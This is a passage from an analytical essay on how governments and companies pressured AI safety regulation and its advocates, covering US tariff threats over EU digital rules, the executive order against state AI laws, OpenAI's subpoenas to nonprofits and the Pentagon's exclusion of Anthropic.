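The test in the fourth step is broad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Section 301 Tariffs to Address Forced Labor* (2026), a practice can be unreasonable without violating any American legal right if it is "unfair and inequitable". The law also sets no maximum tariff. The main check is that importers, who pay the tariffs, can sue. Judges have traditionally deferred less to an agency such as USTR than to a president, so a careless investigation carries some legal risk.

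USTR can move much faster than the deadlines require. Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026) describes a forced-labour case in which USTR reached its finding 82 days after opening the investigation. The tariffs took effect hours after USTR finalised them.

### Pressure over AI rules and over other digital rules

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and a voluntary code of practice helps developers comply with those rules. In April 2025, while experts were still drafting the code, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to argue against adopting it in its current form. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) reported that the code would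 hold developers to stricter standards on transparency, risk and copyright.

Governments often lobby one another this way. Kroet's *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* describes the letter as one of many complaints about the code and mentions no tariff threat. Publishers thought the code did too little to protect copyright, and Meta had already said it wouldn't sign. But Trump announced tariffs on most of the world the same month, so European officials would have known he could also use tariffs against them.

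The explicit tariff threats have concerned rules other than AI laws. The Digital Markets Act limits how the largest online platforms can favour their own services, and the Digital Services Act deals with illegal content on them. Some European countries also tax the revenue of large digital companies. In September 2025, Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation over a $3.5 billion fine on Google's advertising business (The Washington Times, 2025). In June 2026, he threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries planning new digital taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

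The July fine was for breaches of the Digital Markets Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), €460 million was for favouring Google's own services in search results, and €430 million was for restricting app developers who wanted to direct customers to cheaper offers outside Google's app store.

| Date | US measure against the EU | Stated reason | Position in late November 2026 |
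|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Letter | AI code of practice | Code in use |
| September 2025 | Threat of a Section 301 case | Fine on Google's advertising business | No case |
| June 2026 | Threat of 100% tariffs | New digital taxes | No Section 301 case |
| July 2026 | Threat of a Section 301 case | Fine on Google's search and app store | No case |
| July 2026 | 10% tariff | Weak enforcement of a ban on forced-labour imports | In force |
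| November 2026 | Proposed 15% tariff | Industrial overcapacity | Hearing due in January 2027 |

The threats over competition and tax are only indirect evidence about AI safety rules, but they give the Commission an idea of what might happen if it penalised an American developer under the AI Act. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover on providers of general-purpose models.

### Whether the promised investigation opened

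On 24 July, Trump wrote that the United States would "immediately initiate" a Section 301 investigation into the EU's fines. He predicted that the EU would have to reverse the fines and that a substantial tariff would follow (Hallam, 2026, *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines*). He described the post as notice of an investigation, but the law requires USTR to publish a formal notice.

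USTR had apparently not opened the investigation by the end of November. Covington's August survey mentions the fines only as something USTR "may" investigate. The Congressional Research Service's list of all six Section 301 investigations since 2025, updated on 2 November, includes none about the EU's digital rules. On 22 November, Politico reported that USTR was preparing to investigate digital rules in the EU, South Korea and Australia, according to the Korean broadcaster SBS (*트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토*). Writing in Townhall six days later, John Czwartacki, who served in Trump's first administration, was still urging him to open the investigation.

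By then, 127 days had passed since Trump's post. The forced-labour case had taken only 134 days from its opening to tariffs on 60 economies, so procedure doesn't explain the delay. The administration may have been using the threat to bargain or been busy with other cases. Mason notes in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* that Trump has carried out some of his tariff threats and retreated from others.

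Mason also notes that Trump could revive a first-term investigation of European digital taxes. That might save time, but the earlier cases are not a strong precedent. USTR investigated digital taxes in 11 jurisdictions in 2019 and 2020 and proposed tariffs in some cases, but never collected any.

The White House announced the forced-labour tariffs on the day of the Google fine, but they were not retaliation for it. USTR had opened the case in March, after the Supreme Court struck down Trump's earlier global tariffs, and the case covered countries that supply over 99% of American imports. The EU received the lower of two rates because it bans imports made with forced labour, though USTR thinks it enforces the ban poorly.

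The overcapacity case, also from March, concerns government policies that lead factories to produce more than the market would support. In November, USTR found against 14 of the 16 economies it investigated and proposed a tariff of up to 15% for the EU, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *U.S. Trade Representative Issues Determination In Structural Excess Capacity Investigations* (2026). Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Proposes Additional Section 301 Tariffs On 13 Countries* (2026) explains that the proposed rates are meant to cover both cases together, so the 15% would not be added to the existing 10%.

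In April, the US Trade Representative's office was investigating South Korea, Australia and the EU under Section 301 over forced labour and, for South Korea and the EU, overcapacity. A report that month in The Korea Times (2026) could give the impression that the investigations were about digital rules, because it mentioned them while reporting that Trade Representative Jamieson Greer wanted "outcomes" on those rules from all three.

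### Are the European rules discriminatory?

American officials say the EU targets American companies because they are successful. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), Greer said the EU's fines on Google add up to more than 2% of the EU's budget, a larger share than many member states contribute. He also accused the Commission of forcing Google to transfer technology and of putting users' privacy at risk, and said "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire."

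Greer's case also rests on the July 2025 trade deal between the EU and the United States, which caps American tariffs on most European goods at 15%. According to Bloomberg Government's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025), he said the deal contains language against discrimination towards American digital companies. If the EU has broken that commitment, a tariff would be closer to enforcing an agreement than to attacking a regulator.

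Some also suspect that the EU wants the money from fines. Czwartacki quotes the French minister Benjamin Haddad calling a Google fine of about $5 billion "a new revenue stream" that could reduce what member states pay into the EU budget. The remark is awkward for the EU, though a French minister doesn't decide whom the Commission fines.

Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, complained that the Digital Markets Act forces the company to remove live prices from search results and weaken safety protections in its app store, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026).

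The Commission replies that it is protecting consumers and smaller companies, and that the best products should win on merit. Ireland's ambassador in Washington, Geraldine Byrne Nason, told Bloomberg, "We do not discriminate." The Commission's spokesperson, Paula Pinho, welcomed talks but said the EU would preserve its regulatory "autonomy" (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*).

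The charge that EU rules discriminate against American companies has some merit in the case of the Digital Markets Act. The act covers companies based on size, not nationality, including ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. But few European platforms are large enough to qualify, so most of the burden falls on American ones. The charge is weaker against the AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models also apply to European developers such as Mistral.

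Not all Americans who favour retaliation want it immediately. In *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in detail for a case against the Digital Markets Act, but treats it as a fallback if talks with the European Commission fail.

### Did the threats change EU policy?

According to the Romanian agency Mediafax, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that tariff threats had influenced how the European Commission handled cases against American companies over the previous 18 months, and had divided officials over how firmly to enforce the new rules. One official told the newspaper that they weren't stupid and avoided needless provocation over technology. Anthony Whelan, the Commission's most senior competition official, denied that political pressure stopped the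 Commission from opening investigations.

Both statements can be true, because the Commission can open every case it wants and still be careful about when it decides them and how much it fines. The July fine was about 0.25% of the $403 billion in revenue that Google's parent company reported for the previous year, while the Digital Markets Act allows up to 10%. The low fine may reflect fear of tariffs, caution about a new law that the courts have hardly tested, or both.

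But the threats didn't stop enforcement. Trump had threatened a Section 301 case over Google ten months earlier, and 25 American lawmakers asked him to open one in the week of the July decision, but the Commission still fined Google. It had also fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million in December 2025.

Smaller economies have given way more visibly. After pressure from Trump, Canada dropped its digital tax hours before it was due to take effect, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. South Korea promised in a joint statement with the United States not to discriminate against American companies in its digital laws. In April 2026, Greer told a member of Congress who asked about that promise that he was "holding their feet to the fire", according to IELP Blog's *Jamieson Greer on Not Getting Fooled by Discriminatory EU Tech Regulations*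 (2026).

The evidence is weaker for AI rules. The Commission missed its deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code of practice, days after the American letter became public. But an official in its AI Office told Kroet that participants in the drafting, who numbered about 1,000, had asked for more time to comment, and that American companies had not become less cooperative since Trump took office. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused large technology companies of using privileged access to weaken the code, which the Commission denied. If the code did become weaker, the companies' lobbying could explain that even without the letter.

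The letter may have affected the code's wording, but the Commission still published the code in July 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed it.

The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, looks at first like a larger concession. It delays the rules for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or control medical devices. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

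The Trump administration had criticised the EU's digital rules for stifling innovation, so the delay gave it something it wanted. But executives from dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had also publicly asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late too, which would have been a problem regardless of who was US president.

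The choice of rules to delay is more informative, and it points to domestic demand more than American pressure. If the Commission had mainly wanted to please Washington, it would have started with the duties on general-purpose models, which fall heavily on American developers and were the subject of the American letter. The Omnibus left those duties in force and postponed rules that affect thousands of European banks, employers and manufacturers. American pressure may still have made the delay easier to agree on.

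### The executive order against state AI laws

Trump signed an order in December 2025, after Congress had declined to override state AI laws. In it, he objected to state-by-state rules for much the same reasons as Leading the Future. The order relies on two main threats.

One threat is litigation. The order told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the grounds that they interfere with trade between states or conflict with federal rules. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws, some of which the task force might challenge.

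Under the order, states with onerous AI laws would also lose access to the money left over from a $42 billion federal programme for expanding broadband after the networks are paid for. The order told other agencies to consider giving certain grants only to states that have no such laws or agree not to enforce them while they receive the money.

The order does not invalidate any state law, since only a court or Congress can do that. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. In April it joined a lawsuit by xAI, Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination that Trump's order had criticised. This is a modest use of the power, and a judge still makes the decision.

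The funding threat is legally weaker. Congress controls federal spending, and courts expect conditions on grants to states to be clear in advance and related to the purpose of the money. Rural broadband has little connection to AI safety rules, so a state that lost funds would have a reasonable case. But a governor planning a budget may not want to risk years of litigation, so the threat can work before an agency withholds anything. The threat did not, however, stop Governor Hochul from signing the RAISE Act.

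American states are better protected than foreign governments in that they can ask a federal court to block an unlawful condition on their federal funds. The EU has no comparable court to turn to in a trade dispute with the United States, although American importers can challenge the tariffs for their own reasons.

### Applying the four tests

The companies that must obey European rules bear most of the cost. The EU may give up some investment and new products, as when a developer releases a model there late, but it also collects the fines. The Digital Markets Act mainly benefits European consumers and Google's competitors, so there is little reason to call it a contribution to a global common good. The AI code is a better candidate, because a developer that reduces the risk of a serious accident protects people everywhere. American states are in a similar position, since a safety law in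 New York may protect people in Texas.

A regulator that fines a company is also more like a punisher than a contributor. The Commission fined Google for breaking a rule, and Trump threatened the EU over the fine the next day. In a laboratory experiment, his threat would be counter-punishment. For it to be antisocial too, the EU would have to be contributing at least as much as the United States, and the two governments disagree about what counts as a contribution.

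Tariffs cost the country that imposes them. If a European machine costs $100 and the exporter doesn't lower its price, a 15% tariff adds $15 to the American buyer's bill. The US Treasury receives the $15, so the country as a whole loses mainly when Americans go without the machine or buy a worse or more expensive one instead. If the exporter cuts its price to keep the sale, Europe bears part of the cost. The Korea Times' *US poised to unveil new tariffs targeting S. Korea* (2026) reports that Trump's tariffs have contributed to higher consumer prices. It also cites a poll after the November midterm elections in which 62% of respondents supported efforts to repeal the tariffs.

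Importers and shoppers pay for a tariff, but they are mostly not the people who would gain from it. Google, for example, would benefit if the EU withdrew its fines. In the evolutionary models, retaliation that earns nothing dies out because it makes the retaliator poorer, but that pressure is weak when officials decide to retaliate, shoppers pay and companies benefit. A threat that the government never carries out costs even less, though its targets may eventually stop believing it.

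The July threat was plainly a response to the EU's rules, because Trump listed the fines that had provoked it. The letter about the AI code was also a response to a rule, but it imposed no penalty. USTR would almost certainly have imposed or proposed the forced-labour and overcapacity tariffs even if the Commission had never fined Google, since they target dozens of economies with very different digital rules. The executive order is clearly a response to regulation, since it selects states by their AI laws.

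A tariff over Google's fine would go well beyond declining to deal with the EU, because it would hit companies that make cars, machines or wine and have no say in how the Commission treats search engines. Hegseth's order to contractors similarly reached companies with no part in the dispute over Claude. Withholding broadband money would have the same defect, because it would hurt residents rather than the legislators who passed the AI law. A lawsuit, by contrast, challenges the law directly, and a state that wins keeps its law.

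## Pressure on safety advocates

Individuals and small organisations that argue for AI safety rules have come under pressure too. In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised it, and a White House adviser accused Anthropic of frightening people to win regulations that suited it. Both had practical reasons, but psychologists have found that people can also resent those who behave better than the norm, even when it does them no harm.

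### Resentment of people who do better

In *The desire to expel unselfish members from the group*, Parks and Stone (2010) set out to study how groups treat members who abuse a public good. Participants unexpectedly also wanted to expel members who gave a lot and used little of what the group provided, even though such members leave more for everyone else. Two follow-up studies found the same thing and ruled out the possibility that participants thought the generous member was confused or unpredictable. In a fourth study, some participants thought the generous member was setting an undesirable standard and others thought the member was breaking the rules, and both groups wanted the member expelled.

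According to WSU News, participants often complained that the person "is making me look bad", and a few suspected ulterior motives. Parks thought people rejected in this way might give up or try even harder.

A stated wish to expel someone is weaker evidence than a fine that the punisher has to pay for. *Do-Gooder Derogation* (Minson and Monin, 2011) has the same limitation. It studied what meat-eaters think of vegetarians by asking 47 American students who ate meat to rate people's morality from −3 (extremely immoral) to +3 (extremely moral), and to guess what ratings vegetarians would give.

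| Who is rated | Students' own rating | Rating they expected from vegetarians |
|---|---|---|
| The student | 1.60 | −0.47 |
| Most non-vegetarians | 0.21 | −0.87 |
| Most vegetarians | 0.53 | 2.02 |

The students thought vegetarians were slightly more moral than other people, but expected vegetarians to see a gap about nine times as large. When asked for three words that came to mind about vegetarians, 47% wrote at least one negative word, such as "preachy", "self-righteous" or "annoying". The more superior a student expected vegetarians to feel, the more negative that student's words were (a correlation of −0.52).

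That correlation could mean that people who dislike vegetarians also assume they are smug. Minson and Monin therefore ran a second study with 255 students. Half considered how vegetarians would judge them and then rated vegetarians on traits such as kindness and intelligence, while the other half gave their ratings first. Thinking about the judgement first made the ratings less favourable, but only by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale. Minson and Monin attribute this to anticipated reproach, in which people expect a moral minority to look down on them and so belittle it in self-defence.

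The students overestimated the reproach. In a follow-up survey of 67 people, meat-eaters expected vegetarians to rate them at −1.14, but the vegetarians rated them −0.33 on average.

Students who had already had the chance to criticise vegetarians also defended meat-eating slightly less strongly. Minson and Monin hadn't predicted this result, and it was statistically weak, but it raises the possibility that people can insult a campaigner and still move towards the campaigner's position.

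An earlier experiment they describe is closer to the case of a developer refusing a contract its rivals accept. Participants judged someone who had refused, on principle, to pick a suspect from a police line-up in which the evidence pointed to the only Black man. Observers liked the refuser better than someone who had picked the Black man, but participants who had picked him themselves disliked the refuser.

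An AI company that fears a cautious rival will raise the standard has a material reason to object, because customers or legislators may soon expect the same of it. If its leaders instead expect reproach, the only threat is to their opinion of themselves, so they could resent the rival even if nobody would ever make them follow its example.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home at dinner time and served him with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin is general counsel of Encode, which had three full-time employees and was campaigning for SB 53, a California bill on AI transparency. The bill required developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it at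 the end of September, and Calvin described the subpoena publicly on 10 October.

OpenAI issued the subpoena in its litigation with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company from restructuring. OpenAI began as a charity and wanted to restructure to give its for-profit business more independence from the nonprofit that controlled it. Encode had filed an amicus brief, an outsider's argument to the court, supporting some of Musk's claims.

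After Calvin's post, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published the list of documents the company had asked for. *OpenAI #15*, a blog post by thezvi that is very critical of OpenAI, reproduces all nine requests. The table groups them by subject.

| What OpenAI asked Encode for | Requests | Limited to named outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's role in Encode's founding, funding and open letter to OpenAI | 3 | Yes |
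| Coordination or messages about OpenAI or the lawsuit | 2 | Yes: Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute |
| Bids to buy OpenAI | 1 | No |
| All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | 1 | No |
| All documents about OpenAI's governance and structure | 1 | No |
| All documents about SB 53 or its effect on OpenAI | 1 | No |

Calvin says that Encode has never spoken to Musk or received money from him, and that the last request would have covered his private messages to legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accuses OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate people while the bill was still under debate. Encode objected to the subpoena and handed over nothing. He says OpenAI never replied.

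OpenAI sent similar demands to at least three other groups. Tyler Johnston, who founded a small watchdog called the Midas Project, said he would gladly have told the company that Musk didn't fund him, but OpenAI had asked for what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. Johnston wrote that he "got a knock" at his door in Oklahoma. According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*, he was in California at the time and received the two 15-page subpoenas by email, so his experience was probably less dramatic than Calvin's.

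#### OpenAI's reasons

Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind its critics. He thought it odd for a safety group to side with Musk, who runs a rival AI company, and said Encode hadn't fully disclosed its funding. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, as saying that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when asked who pays them.

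OpenAI had some basis for suspecting that Musk was funding its critics. He had offered $97.4 billion for the company in February 2025, and it was countersuing him over what it called a campaign of harassment. If he had secretly paid nonprofits to attack OpenAI, that would have been relevant evidence. Kwon also said that subpoenas are routine, that deputies often serve them as a second job, and that the process server had telephoned Calvin beforehand. He said that lawyers usually begin by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate, and that OpenAI had never opposed SB 53.

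Calvin disputes the last claim. While the bill was being negotiated, OpenAI wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. This could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from much of the law. The proposal gave OpenAI a reason to care what Encode was telling legislators, though it didn't amount to opposing the whole bill.

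Michael Page, a former litigator who worked at OpenAI and later joined the campaign against its restructuring, argued that filing an amicus brief doesn't make a group a party to a case, and that nonprofits often file such briefs and are very rarely subpoenaed for it. Delaware's attorney general had filed one too, and Page joked that her subpoena must be on its way. He added that Encode's brief included information about its funding, and that the other groups he knew of had never filed one in the Musk case, but all of the groups had campaigned against the restructuring.

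The courts provide little help in deciding who is right. Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that in late August a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI, for the time being, from seeking more evidence about Musk's offer and Meta's possible role in it. That decision suggests OpenAI was asking for a lot, but it concerned the takeover bid, not the nonprofits.

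Most of the requests to Encode fit OpenAI's explanation, but the request about SB 53 fits it poorly. Even if Musk had funded the campaign for the bill, OpenAI could have asked about his involvement without asking for everything else. The journalist Timothy Lee raised the possibility that aggressive outside lawyers drafted the request without much supervision. Kwon defended the subpoenas as a routine step rather than offering that explanation.

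#### Dissent at OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded to Calvin the same day, writing that he was possibly risking his "whole career". He said the subpoenas didn't "seem great" and that the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". But he agreed with his colleagues that Musk was "certainly out to get us", and he thought OpenAI could fight Musk using already public information. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, praised some of its safety work but condemned what she called the "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work.

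Achiam compared the episode to an earlier crisis over nondisparagement agreements. In 2024, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo revealed that the company had threatened to take away departing employees' equity unless they agreed not to criticise it. Such a threat deters criticism in advance, unlike a subpoena sent to someone who has already spoken. OpenAI quickly dropped the threat once it became public, and Achiam called Kokotajlo's decision to speak up "heroic".

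### The accusation of regulatory capture

Four days after Calvin's post, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked Anthropic on X in response to an essay by the company's co-founder Jack Clark. The essay described AI as a "real and mysterious creature", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that he also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

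Regulatory capture happens when a company gets regulators or legislators to serve its interests instead of the public's. The charge deserves to be taken seriously because a large developer can afford compliance costs that a startup can't. Even when a law exempts startups, their investors may worry if dozens of states are considering laws that don't. Warnings about how dangerous AI could become also promote it as powerful, which can help a company that sells it.

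In *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, Nolan (2025) reports that Sacks also argued that state-by-state rules would help China. Sacks's colleague Sriram Krishnan accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to make law for the whole country.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) replied at greater length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, saying the company preferred a national standard to a patchwork of state laws but couldn't wait for Congress. Anthropic had supported SB 53 and proposed an early version of its exemption for companies with less than $500 million in annual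 revenue. Amodei added that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

The exemption is good evidence against the charge as Sacks made it, because a company that wanted to burden startups would be unlikely to ask the state to exempt them. It doesn't rule out a milder form of self-interest. Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back SB 53, and a disclosure law helps whichever large company finds disclosure easiest. However, its largest rivals can easily publish safety protocols too, so any advantage was probably small.

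Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic. When Bloomberg suggested that his criticism had led to federal scrutiny of the company, he wrote that "nothing could be further from the truth" and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Anthropic's Claude app for government use. In his view, Anthropic had chosen to present itself as an enemy of the administration. Amodei had given him some grounds for this view by comparing Trump to a "feudal warlord" and criticising his policy on exporting AI chips to China.

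People with their own interests then joined the quarrel. Reid Hoffman, a partner at a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". He also praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and said that some other labs clearly disregarded safety. Hoffman did not include Musk's xAI among the labs he praised, and Musk endorsed Sacks's reply.

### A false account, and hostility towards AI companies

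The most serious recent allegation concerns Leading the Future, the super PAC that campaigned against Alex Bores. *Bleeding the Future*, a 2026 campaign page by QuitGPT, alleges that the group ran a false account on X under the name "Jonathan Doomer" to frame activists and call for political violence. If true, this would be much worse than a hostile advertisement, because it could have led the public or the police to treat peaceful campaigners as dangerous.

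QuitGPT opposes Leading the Future and cites a post by the Midas Project, another opponent and one of the groups OpenAI had subpoenaed. An anonymous account could belong to a supporter acting alone, an actual extremist or someone who enjoys causing trouble. Without independent confirmation, the allegation isn't evidence of what the super PAC did.

Critics of AI companies can be harsh too. QuitGPT organises a boycott of ChatGPT and claims to have inspired millions to delete it. It has also brought together more than 50 organisations to ask politicians to pledge to refuse money from the super PAC Leading the Future, which it says it wants to make "toxic". Senator Ed Markey and several other politicians have signed the pledge. The campaign tells voters that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC, though individuals gave nearly all of its money.

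Some of the anger targets individual employees. *OpenAI #15* urged the company to fire Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, and quoted another critic who called him a "world-class bully". This is ordinary political language, but it can be unpleasant for him.

OpenAI could reasonably feel that its critics are the ones punishing a contributor. It publishes safety research that Calvin himself praised, has signed the EU's code of practice, and lets US and British government institutes test its models. A company that did none of this might attract less attention from safety advocates, because they would have no promises to hold it to.

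### Were these acts punishment?

Calvin could presumably earn more at a law firm, so he may be giving something up for others. But the developers SB 53 regulates bear most of its cost, so an attack on him, like one on Bores, is closer to counter-punishment. The campaign against OpenAI's restructuring is similar, since its supporters wanted the company to keep a constraint it had accepted at its founding and now found expensive. Anthropic fits the description of a contributor better because SB 53 binds it too, though complying may have cost it little.

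OpenAI's legal fees were trivial for a company worth about $500 billion. Encode needed legal help as well, and Page called the subpoenas "an effective tax on criticism". The publicity, which OpenAI doesn't seem to have expected, probably hurt it more than the fees did, whereas Sacks gave up almost nothing by writing his post.

Opposition to the restructuring predicts who was subpoenaed better than support for SB 53 or Musk does. The subpoena to the Midas Project didn't mention the bill, and several recipients had no part in the lawsuit. These would be odd targets if OpenAI mainly wanted to punish advocates of AI regulation. Sacks, by contrast, complained specifically about state regulation, so his post was clearly a response to Anthropic's advocacy.

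Asking a critic about Musk's money is an ordinary part of a lawsuit against Musk, and the answer would have been useful to OpenAI even if Encode had come to no harm. The requests for every funder and every message about a pending bill went further. But information about OpenAI's opponents' contacts might have helped its lobbying, so these requests need not have been meant to harm Encode.

Publicly accusing a company of self-interest isn't punishment by this standard, and people who demand regulation have to expect it. The accusation matters more when it comes from an official whose colleagues buy software and enforce laws. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reports that Amodei met Trump administration officials in December 2025 to repair relations, so the company evidently valued their goodwill. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk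 three months later, but that followed a dispute over contract terms, which Sacks's post does not explain.

### Resentment or material interest?

Material interest is enough to explain the subpoenas, without assuming that OpenAI was hostile to its critics. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its restructuring, and the groups it subpoenaed were urging them not to.

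Resentment seems more plausible in Sacks's case, because he objected to Anthropic's tone as well as its policies. Hegseth later complained of the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", much like what the students wrote about vegetarians. But officials may also have been angry simply because their president had been called a feudal warlord.

The line-up experiment suggests a better test, which is to compare people who have given up a safety limit with people who never faced the choice. If anticipated reproach drives hostility, the first group should feel more resentment toward a developer that keeps its limit. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court, which is slight evidence against this, though few of them can have personally decided which military contracts to accept. A cleaner case would be a developer that quietly turned down profitable work and asked nothing of anyone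 else. Its rivals would gain customers, so if they still made an effort to belittle it, their financial interests wouldn't explain why.

Resentment may matter more among voters than among the people attacking safety advocates. The meat-eaters Minson and Monin studied overestimated how harshly vegetarians judged them, and voters may likewise readily believe that safety advocates are self-righteous or secretly self-interested. Someone with a purely financial reason to oppose a safety rule can exploit that belief by calling the rule's supporters hypocrites, as Think Big did with Bores. Advocates could weaken this attack by showing that they don't look down on people who disagree with them. They can do little about the fear of being held to a higher standard, because safety rules are meant to raise the standard.

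## What happened where the targets survived

The model set out earlier predicts that attacks on surviving targets will fade if the attackers only lose from them, and continue if the attackers gain. By late November 2026, Anthropic had survived the first nine months of its exclusion by the Pentagon and sold shares to the public. Alex Bores had lost his election, but his law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News, and lawmakers who wrote other state AI laws had won seats in Congress.

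### Anthropic's revenue before and after the designation

Anthropic had to publish accounts to go public, and these cover the months before and after the designation on 3 March. The table also shows each quarter's revenue as an annual rate.

| Quarter | Revenue | Annualised | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | $2.0 billion | $8.2 billion | Annual total minus the first nine months |
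| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $18.9 billion | Half-year total minus the second quarter |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $46.2 billion | Anthropic's filing |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $67.8 billion | Anthropic's filing |

The figures for the last two quarters come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The totals used for the first two quarters come from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) and ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026).

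Earlier press reports relied on a "run rate", which scales up recent sales to a full year. Particle News reported that Anthropic put its run rate at roughly $14 billion in February and $47 billion by the start of June. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, put it above $65 billion at the end of July. These figures fit the accounts fairly well but are less reliable because a company can choose which weeks to scale up. Anthropic left the figure blank in its first public prospectus, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

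The designation had no visible effect on these totals. Revenue more than doubled in the quarter that included it and more than doubled again in the next. The designation may still have hurt Anthropic, which might have grown even faster without it. Even a $2 billion loss would be hard to see, because it would be only about 6% of revenue over the first nine months.

Anthropic's growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, and the company returned to an operating loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames unpopular models, customers' concerns about data retention, and strong competition from OpenAI. The government may also have contributed. In June, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all customers to ensure compliance, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could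 hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. It is unclear whether the restrictions were retaliation, because officials also had an ordinary security reason to worry about a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities.

Judge Lin also suspended the harshest measure, Hegseth's order to contractors, before Anthropic had to survive it for long. The order could have made Amazon, Google and Microsoft choose between the military and Anthropic, because all three sell to the Pentagon. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through their marketplaces, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Anthropic's revenue therefore shows that it could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, but is little evidence of whether it could have survived a general boycott.

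Anthropic still warns investors that customers may delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection, whoever wins in court, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that the prospectus also lists investigations, selective enforcement and unfavourable visa decisions among the possible consequences of Anthropic's positions on safety. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the list isn't evidence that officials are planning any of this.

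### The Pentagon kept up the exclusion

Hegseth boasted in June that his department had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever". The Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single supplier, according to Fortune (2026).

On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the Pentagon's Emil Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. His description makes the limits sound broader than the two in the court record, but he was complaining about what the Pentagon can buy, which is much closer to an ordinary customer's objection than Hegseth's February post was.

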